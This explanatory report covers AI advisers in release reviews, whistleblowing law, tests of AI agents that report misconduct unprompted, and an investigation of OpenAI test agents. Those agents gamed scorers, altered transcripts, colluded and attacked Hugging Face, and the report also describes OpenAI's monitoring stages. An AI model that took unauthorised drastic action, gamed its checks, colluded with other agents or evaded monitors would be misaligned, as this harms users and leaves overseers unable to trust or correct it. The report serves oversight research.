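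The effect varies in strength. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the clearest cases of automation bias often involved online workers judging things they had no knowledge of or stake in. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own jobs, though the radiologists are an exception. By contrast, in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for real consultations, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had used the chatbot's assessments. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

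The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Both conditions are likely at an AI company, where the staff believe in the product and objecting to a release creates a lot of work for the person who objects.

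### What reduces it

Measuring automation bias properly means counting how often people abandon a correct first judgment after getting wrong advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. This requires people to write down their own view before they see the AI's, which is also one of the proposed remedies. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which doing so reduced over-reliance. But all participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did this and still ended up less accurate than the AI. The step wasn't enough to bring them up to the AI's accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much it helped because no group skipped it.

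Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of remedies. They showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for sentences where its confidence was low. Some groups saw only the search results, or those results plus the passages the AI had picked out as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

Only the combination of search results and selected evidence raised overall accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. With this help, raters did better on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). The groups that saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The raters had seen several warnings that the AI could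 mislead them.

| Remedy | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations that software has verified, in a debate | Khan and colleagues | 88% correct, against 60% unaided |
| Evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues | Helped at first, but not once raters had practised |
| Arguments for both answers before talking to the AI | Recchia and colleagues | More accurate when the AI was wrong, no significant gain overall |
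| Full arguments for both verdicts, in one round | Jain and colleagues | No over-reliance, but no gain |
| Explanations or confidence scores | Vaccaro and colleagues | No significant effect on the team's advantage or loss |
| A possible bonus for good questioning | Recchia and colleagues | No significant effect |

Reading arguments for both sides seems to make people more sceptical in general. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, talking to the AI multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about 5 on average, but by only about 3 if they had first read a case for each answer. This helped them when the AI was wrong but hurt them somewhat when it was right.

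Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate with practice, improving from 75.1% to 82.7% without any help. By then, showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. When the AI rated the sentences on which its confidence was high and people assisted with evidence rated the rest, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Unassisted but more practised raters later reached 90.3% in the same arrangement. A company that introduces an AI assistant for its reviewers would therefore need to test it again as they gain experience, and should be careful not to credit the tool with improvement that comes from practice.

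### An adviser that argues too well

All these remedies assume that the reviewer can resist the AI at least some of the time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is in a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. People first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

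The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, an AI increased real donations to a charity, relative to the control group, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

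The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

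The participants gave opinions on policy, with no files to check and no duty to get the answer right, so a professional reviewer would probably be harder to persuade. But the finding about volume applies directly to a release review. If it takes ten minutes to check a claim, 12 claims take two hours and 37 take more than six. A launch team with a good writing model can produce a long, well-referenced case with almost no effort, and the panel has to check it before the launch date. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but in a release review it only has to last until the panel votes.

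An AI adviser's persuasiveness helps reviewers when its advice is right, but average accuracy can hide the harm it does when the advice is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right in 90% of cases, and a reviewer who ignores it is right in 60%. The reviewer cannot tell when the adviser is wrong, so they follow its wrong advice as often as its right advice.

| Cases | Reviewer follows the AI half the time | Reviewer follows it 90% of the time |
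|---|---|---|
| All cases | 75% correct | 87% correct |
| Only those where the AI is wrong | 30% correct | 6% correct |

A more persuasive adviser raises the reviewer's score from 75% to 87%, but the reviewer then almost never catches the adviser's mistakes. The higher score is misleading if the company keeps a human reviewer mainly to catch those mistakes.

Khan and colleagues found that making a single adviser more persuasive made AI judges less accurate, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. When two debaters argued opposing sides, the judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers. Nobody knows whether this would hold for debaters that were trying to deceive, or for questions that can't be settled with a quotation.

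### AI help for a release panel

The panel in the release case could use an AI critic to look for missing evidence (such as the skipped test), argue the opposing side, or forecast what will happen after the release.

These experiments best support using AI to look for missing evidence. For each test the safety framework requires, the AI would list the file that contains the result or note that it found none. Staff would then check the gaps it reported. This resembles the work on code, where the AI found more faults than people did and people removed its false complaints. Because McAleese and colleagues' reviewers seldom added to the comments they received, panel members should write down what evidence they would want before they open the AI's list. The list should also leave out any opinion on whether to release the model, since it was verdicts that misled Jain and colleagues' raters.

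The panel could hear the opposing case by having one AI system argue for the release and another for delay. Both would have the same length limit, so neither could gain an advantage by writing more, and both would have to quote the company's records for each factual claim. Software or junior staff could check the quotations before the panel reads them. If the launch team has already submitted its own polished case, an AI arguing for delay is more useful than another adviser for the launch. The evidence for using debate in this setting is weaker, because debate has worked best when the answer was in a text that both sides could read. If nobody ran the test, neither side can quote its result, and they have to argue about how much the missing result matters.

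Forecasting has the least support, since none of these experiments tested people who forecast with AI help. Asking several models would add little, because their forecasting errors are so strongly correlated. If a panel uses AI forecasts anyway, it should ask for predictions that it can score later, such as the probability that outsiders get past the model's safeguards within 30 days. A common score is

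(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone does get past the safeguards, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and one of 80% scores 0.04, and lower is better. After enough releases, the panel would learn whose forecasts to trust. It would learn little about the releases it had blocked, however, because nobody would see what those models would have done.

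None of these experiments involved a real company decision, though the chatbot trial did involve real medical consultations. The experiments' questions mostly had known answers and took minutes or hours, and the people answering them gained nothing from giving a particular answer. A decision to release an AI system combines technical evidence with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and members of the review panel may own shares in the company.

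A randomised trial on real releases would also be slow. Suppose panels catch a serious omission 60% of the time without AI help and 80% of the time with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 reviews with AI help and 80 without, and all 160 would have to contain a serious omission. A company with ten major releases a year would need at least 16 years. It could get an answer much sooner by taking the files from old releases, removing a test result or planting a misleading one, and asking many small panels to review them with and without an AI critic. The panels would know that no launch depended on their answer, but the task and the type of documents would match those in a real review.

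## Whistleblowing: surveys, laws and simulated tests of AI systems that report misconduct

A release panel can weigh only the problems it knows about, and an engineer who knows her team skipped a test may be the only person who can report it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in other industries, whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Those shares leave out fraud that nobody discovered, and a forged invoice is easier to recognise than an inadequate pathogen test. Still, employees evidently notice a lot that auditors miss. AI tools might help the engineer make her report, and an AI agent that found the skipped test might report it itself.

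### What staff know about their reporting channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024, interviewed current and former staff and contractors of leading AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channel, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

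The evidence so far shows that some insiders distrust their companies' reporting channels, but not how common this is. AIWI doesn't say how many people held these views, and those who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six companies, about their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. It has promised a report on the results.

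Only some of the companies have published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the executive in charge of that framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic also promised to monitor and review how well the policy works, which AIWI says no other leading AI company had publicly promised to do.

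At that point Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only parts of one. Google's general code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and the company gave the institute further details in a survey. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

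The whistleblowing policies that outsiders could assess in late 2025 were weak on what happens after someone makes a report. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave every company a zero on whether it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and on whether it lets a whistleblower appeal the outcome.

OpenAI has since fixed the first of these. Its January 2026 policy grew from 3 pages to 13, made AI safety concerns a separate category, and promised to acknowledge reports within two business days and provide an update within 30. It also gave a compliance team the central role in handling reports. The legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, had largely controlled the process before. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It found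 no right of appeal, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and no clear statement of how independent the compliance team is.

Most whistleblowers use internal channels first, and they seem to pay for it. AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter at work, and 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, people who started inside would face retaliation at about six times the rate of people who didn't:

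(95% ÷ 75%) ÷ (5% ÷ 25%) ≈ 6.3

The two groups are different, so this is only a rough indication. Part of the gap also exists because an employer can't punish someone for going to a regulator if it never learns who went.

AIWI also reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed each time. These outcomes may not be typical, because cases that changed nothing are less likely to become well known.

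### What the law protects

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food safety and securities fraud. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing law for AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most leading developers are headquartered in California.

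Section 1102.5 bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. But a company can do something very dangerous without breaking the law. The institute's example is a model that, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If releasing it violates no law, Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who warns the government.

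California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers some of these dangers. It protects warnings about a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model that gave excellent instructions for bombing a building with conventional explosives would probably fall outside the list, no matter how many people it endangered.

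SB 53's AI-specific protection applies to employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on the sales software team who finds a problem may not qualify. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened other safeguards. The law does require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and report on the channel's use to officers and directors every quarter.

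The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold, protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as a model later did.

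| Law | Who | Which reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any law | In force |
| SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage serious AI risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff, probably contractors too | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Pending in Congress |

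Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) interprets the original bill as already covering them. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

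Congress could also weaken California's law, SB 53. A House proposal, the Great American AI Act, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. It was later split into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing a sponsor's office, that this act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Whether SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive depends on the final wording.

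The engineer in the release case is better placed than many under current law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a required test may break the law. If it does, section 1102.5 should protect her when she tells the audit team or a state official, even if the model later proves harmless. Her position would be weaker if the framework said only that the company "may" run the test. Going to a newspaper would be much riskier, because US whistleblower law has not traditionally protected disclosures to the public.

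### Where AI could help a person report

AI seems best suited to assembling the evidence. The engineer could have a model search the logs for missing tests, put the relevant messages in order and cite the file for each, so that the recipient can check the report quickly. As in the experiments with AI critics, the model would suggest gaps and she would confirm them. But she should use only files that her job entitles her to open, because copying others would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

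The engineer may also need help understanding her rights, and these depend on which law applies. Section 1102.5 protects internal reports, for example, but the Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover someone who reports only internally. A chatbot can ask her what she saw, where she works and whom she plans to tell, without her having to let a colleague know she is curious.

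An insider who relies on a chatbot's confident but wrong answer could lose her job. The Institute for Law & AI wrote its guide while SB 53 was still a bill, when the draft set the threshold at 100 people, but the final law set it at 50. A model trained on the guide might repeat the old number. It is safer to use a chatbot to prepare questions for a lawyer than to rely on it for the answers, and AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious.

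AI can disguise the writer's style and remove names and hidden file data from a report, but the facts can still identify the writer. Suppose 12 people attended the meeting at which the team dropped the test. Five of them could open the log folder, and only two of those five work on pathogens. A report that mentions all three details narrows the possible authors to two. A useful tool would count the possible authors after each detail and warn the engineer before the number got too small. She would then have to decide which details to leave out, knowing that each omission could protect her but make the report harder to investigate.

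Agencies that receive whistleblower reports could use AI to sort them by group and urgency and to explain technical terms to officials. Ganz and Koch want every such agency to have AI expertise, but few can easily hire experts. Agencies should take particular care not to discard a true report, because the sender may never try again. Whistleblower reports are likely to be far fewer than the transcripts that monitors read, so a person can probably read them all and use the AI's ranking only to decide which to read first.

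Existing whistleblowing tools mostly connect people with other people. AIWI's Third Opinion lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The EU's AI Office has a secure online channel for reports about AI companies, and Anthropic takes anonymous reports through software from the compliance firm NAVEX. According to their operators' descriptions, none of these relies on AI to judge or write reports. There seems to be no published trial of whether AI help makes whistleblowers' reports more accurate or protects whistleblowers.

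Such a trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give volunteers the files of an invented company with a planted breach and let half the volunteers use an AI assistant. They could then measure how many found the breach, how many made false claims, and how often other volunteers who knew the "staff" could guess who had written the report.

### The employer's own AI

The AI assistant an engineer uses at an AI company usually belongs to her employer. If she asks it whether the law protects people who report their managers, she leaves a dated record of her plans on the company's servers. AIWI tells people who take its survey to use a personal device and a private network, and this advice matters even more for someone drafting an actual report. The risk grows as companies adopt proposals to log and analyse everything their staff ask AI to do. Such logging would also affect employees who don't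 intend to report anything.

Using an outside chatbot keeps the engineer's questions out of her employer's logs but creates a legal problem. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An AI company is neither, so if she pastes her employer's test logs into a rival's chatbot, she may lose that protection and give her employer a strong case against her. She could instead ask the chatbot general questions that contain no company material, or run an open model on her own computer. The documents should go to her lawyer.

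A company could provide an assistant that keeps no logs and is controlled by its internal audit team or an outside body. Employees would have to trust that it kept no logs, and AIWI's interviews suggest that some would not.

### Obstacles that no tool removes

Better evidence doesn't stop an employer from retaliating, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the case may discourage other employees from speaking up. Ganz and Koch propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, which would shift more of the burden of proof to the employer.

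Whistleblowers at AI companies have an unusually large amount of money at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares or similar awards. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly mention equity. A foreign employee can also lose the right to stay in the country, and with it any realistic chance to pursue a claim.

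Confidentiality agreements also deter whistleblowers, even when a court would refuse to enforce them. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked nearly $2 million by refusing. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. He could have learned from an AI system that the clause was probably unenforceable, but he would still have risked the money by relying on that advice.

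Courts and employers do not always treat a warning as whistleblowing if giving such warnings, which lawyers call duty speech, is part of someone's job. A safety tester who tells her manager that a model is dangerous may later be told she was "merely doing her job" and therefore has no claim. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect such reports explicitly, since testers and auditors are most likely to find problems.

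Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act on reports to be as important as whistleblower protections. The incentives to report to federal agencies have recently weakened. SEC payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The proposed AI act would offer no reward.

### Testing whether an AI agent will report

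Unlike employees, AI agents can't lose company shares or a work visa for reporting misconduct, so fear of retaliation need not deter them. Whether they report it depends on how their developers trained them and what their users tell them. Researchers study this by testing agents in fictional companies.

1. They give an agent an ordinary job at the company, such as summarising the week's documents.
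2. They plant evidence of serious wrongdoing among the documents, for example messages about faking the results of a drug trial.
3. They give the agent tools, usually including email. The tools are simulated, so no message leaves the test.
4. They don't ask the agent to report anything.
5. They read what it does, or have another model read it, and count how often it contacts someone outside the conversation.

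The measured rate of whistleblowing depends heavily on which actions are counted. An agent might refuse to continue, question the user, write to the company's compliance office or email a regulator. Only emailing a regulator takes the matter outside the company, but a loose definition of "whistleblowing" could also include writing to the compliance office.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) brought the subject to public attention. In some tests, Opus 4 had access to a command line and a system prompt telling it to "take initiative" or "act boldly". When users in these tests were doing something egregiously wrong, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking them out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police. In one published example, it wrote to US regulators about a plan to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. Earlier models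 had done similar things less readily. The card gives no rate for how often this happened, and the combination of broad access and bold instructions is unusual in ordinary use.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied the causes more systematically, testing models from several developers in varied staged scenarios. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. They rose substantially when the system prompt encouraged the agent to act morally and fell when its task was more complicated. They also fell when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it obvious things to do other than report.

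These results suggest that a model's reporting rate varies with its tasks, tools and system prompt. Agents at real companies have long task lists and many tools, so they probably report less often than agents in a test with a simple task, one shocking document and an email tool. But one sentence in a system prompt can raise the rate again, and the person who writes it may be thinking of customer service, not regulators. A company that wants to know how its agents will behave therefore has to test them with its own prompts and tools.

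Even a low reporting rate can matter at scale. If agents come across something that resembles serious fraud in 10,000 sessions a year and report it to outsiders in 1% of them, they send 100 such reports, which would worry customers. They also stay silent in the other 9,900 sessions, so they would provide very little protection to anyone who counted on them as a safeguard.

Anthropic's first Petri trial, the large test of AI auditors from October 2025, also examined whether models report misconduct for good reasons. The researchers varied how serious the wrongdoing was, how much freedom the agent had and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the familiar pattern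 of a scandal story more than to any actual harm.

As in an audit, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found fewer signs of it in their scenarios than in comparable earlier work. A model that recognised the test could report misconduct more or less often, depending on whether it had learned that testers approve or disapprove of reporting.

### What developers tell their models to do

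Anthropic and OpenAI now both tell their models not to report people to outsiders on their own initiative, but they explain the rule differently.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, accepts that in principle Claude could report severe human misconduct to an appropriate outside party and still be a safe AI system, if it had exhausted its other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out" unauthorised whistleblowing. It argues that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI systems. Anthropic concedes that this may prevent Claude from reporting misconduct that an exemplary human professional would report.

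The document's more general arguments for caution also apply here. Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and people work hard to deceive it. Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so a model that misreads a common type of file could make the same false accusation at every company that uses it.

Claude can still object, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved it for that kind of concern. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell the people it works for about dangerous behaviour by AI systems, including its own, without waiting to be asked.

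The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its legitimate instructions and the Spec itself. The model must not adopt other goals, such as gathering resources, avoiding shutdown or acting as an enforcer of law or morality. Whistleblowing falls under the last of these. The underlying worry is that a model that overrides its users for a good cause will tend to override them in other cases too. The Spec also warns against acting on suspicions or unverified accusations, because doing so could violate people's privacy and other rights.

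OpenAI gives less weight to future improvements in judgement. If a model had excellent judgement, Anthropic's first objection would no longer apply, but the model would still be pursuing a goal nobody had assigned to it.

### Power grabs and planted evidence

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue for AI systems that alert independent parties when someone attempts to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. Those human checks disappear if AI systems replace these people. If a model only refuses to help, the plotter can still try another model or retrain this one, but an alert gives other people a chance to stop the attempt. Fewer people may try to seize power if everyone knows that the models will raise the alarm.

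An internal report is of little use if the head of the company is the plotter. The usual response to wrongdoing at a firm is to tell a manager, which depends on someone higher up being honest.

The case against letting AI systems report misconduct is that they can rarely be sure of what they see. A prankster can write a fake plan for a coup in ten minutes. A rival could plant one in a company's files so that the company's own agents accuse its chief executive. Safety researchers often stage such scenes, and novelists ask for help writing them. A wrongly accused person may face an investigation before anyone learns that the evidence was fiction. Customers who fear false accusations will keep sensitive work away from AI systems, and may choose models from less scrupulous developers.

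A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Let *p* be the probability that the wrongdoing is real, *B* the good that a true report does and *C* the harm that a false one does. Reporting does more good than harm on average if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If stopping a real power grab does 99 times as much good as a false accusation does harm, a model should report when it is more than 1% sure that the power grab is real. But if models see 500 convincing tests, stories and forgeries for every real plot, and can't tell the difference, the probability *p* that a given case is real is only about 0.2%. Reporting to outsiders would then do more harm than good.

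A discreet report to a trained investigator does much less damage when it is wrong. If a mistaken report does a tenth of the harm, the threshold for reporting falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the same evidence justifies a report. This advantage depends on the recipient being honest. If the plotters control the channel and would suppress nine true reports in ten, the expected benefit of reporting also falls to a tenth, and the threshold returns to 1%.

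### A channel chosen in advance

As a middle course, the company can decide beforehand which concerns its agents may report and where. Reporting through that channel is then part of the agent's instructions, so it is compatible with both developers' rules. According to the constitution, some Claude models that work inside Anthropic already have a way to escalate concerns.

In the release case, the agent that finds an empty folder where a test result should be would send the audit team a short note with the folder's location and the rule that requires the test. It would not block the release, contact the press or decide whether anyone had lied. A person would then check the folder. If the results were somewhere else, the mistake would have wasted a few minutes but would not have harmed anyone's reputation.

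Such a channel needs the safeguards that AIWI looks for in channels for people. The recipient should be independent of the team under review, and a named person should have to reply within a fixed time. The company should record the number of reports and their outcomes. It could test the channel by reusing the altered release files from a trial of review panels and counting how often its AI agents report the gap.

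Reports about a company's leaders need to go to someone those leaders can't dismiss. The company could authorise its agents to report a narrow class of concerns, such as evidence of a secret loyalty or an attempt to disable oversight, to a board committee and an embedded evaluator at the same time. Both could examine the evidence before accusing anyone. This would address much of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry without letting each model choose which regulator or journalist to contact. However, the company's leaders would have to set up this channel before they had any misconduct to hide.

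Whistleblower statutes protect people, so an AI system's report gives employees no rights. An engineer who reads an AI agent's note and sees her manager ignore it may still have to make a report in her own name to gain legal protection.

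## What monitoring systems and incident investigations inside AI companies have shown

AI companies use AI monitors to look for problems, rather than relying only on agents to report them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company during tests that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover. The investigation of that attack and the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded afterwards provide some of the most detailed public evidence on how AI overseers perform in real use.

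### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In the process, they discovered one another and set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages.

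Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack from outside the company. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get credit for tasks they couldn't do. They recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents.

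OpenAI acknowledges that it had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The attack therefore provides little evidence of how well those monitors recognise misbehaviour, but it shows that a company can have working monitors and not use them on some of its riskiest activity.

### What three investigators could read in six days

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation became a small trial of Cotra's earlier proposal to redirect AI labour to protective work. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model use.

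OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording everything one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. At 30 seconds per message, reading the board alone would take about 580 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. According to Inc. Russia, Greenblatt said that nobody could have made sense of so much data without AI.

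The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to sort the messages into categories and search all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took the hacking test, so it may have shared blind spots with some of the agents it was analysing, although a different, unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack.

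The investigators found several mistakes in the AI's output. It had trouble telling two kinds of cheating apart, so they merged them. They also had it search for transcripts that agents had altered. It found 96, or about 7%, and every alteration the investigators saw was small. But they came across several altered transcripts that the search had missed, so the true share is probably higher. They also can't rule out more careful alterations that nobody noticed.

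Some results depended on how the investigators worded the question. When they asked the AI which agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, it found that at least 20% had. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%. Both numbers are hard to interpret without the exact instructions given to the AI, so anyone who publishes a count made by an AI should publish the instructions too.

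Other results came from small samples. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs (30%), the agent had at some point received work that traced back to one particularly influential coordinator. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Getting more access let the investigators correct errors that they probably would not have caught by analyzing the same data further. They first thought that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a large project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. They had also noted gaps in their data in their drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back and providing a fuller set of transcripts. An AI reader with the original data could have repeated the misreading across all 70,000 messages.

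The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, or how much the cooperation helped the agents rather than distracting them. A small fraction of the relevant activity is missing from the data. Their analysis also had to stop at July 13, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of which covered whether its safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. It could also redact non-public information. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They admit that while drafting they kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by what they wrote.

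The $400,000 of model use comes to about $300 per transcript. Spending that much on each of the 100,000 transcripts that one of Anthropic's monitors flags every week would cost about $30 million a week. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Hugging Face transcripts were unusually long and the money also paid for analysing the message board and running experiments. But it helps explain why routine monitoring begins with much cheaper methods.

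### How OpenAI monitors its agents now

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* organises the company's response around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI described its expanded monitoring on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four automated stages, followed by human review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the stages in full.

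| Stage | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in a model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes on, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer model | An agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Suspicious cases go on |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Serious cases go on or, for some work, directly to a person |
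| Automated investigation | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation | The system decides whether to alert a person |
| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | They contain the incident or dismiss the alert |

The probes are small classifiers that need little compute. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms. The company's most sensitive activity skips them and goes straight to the reviewer model. That includes all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the company's most advanced models.

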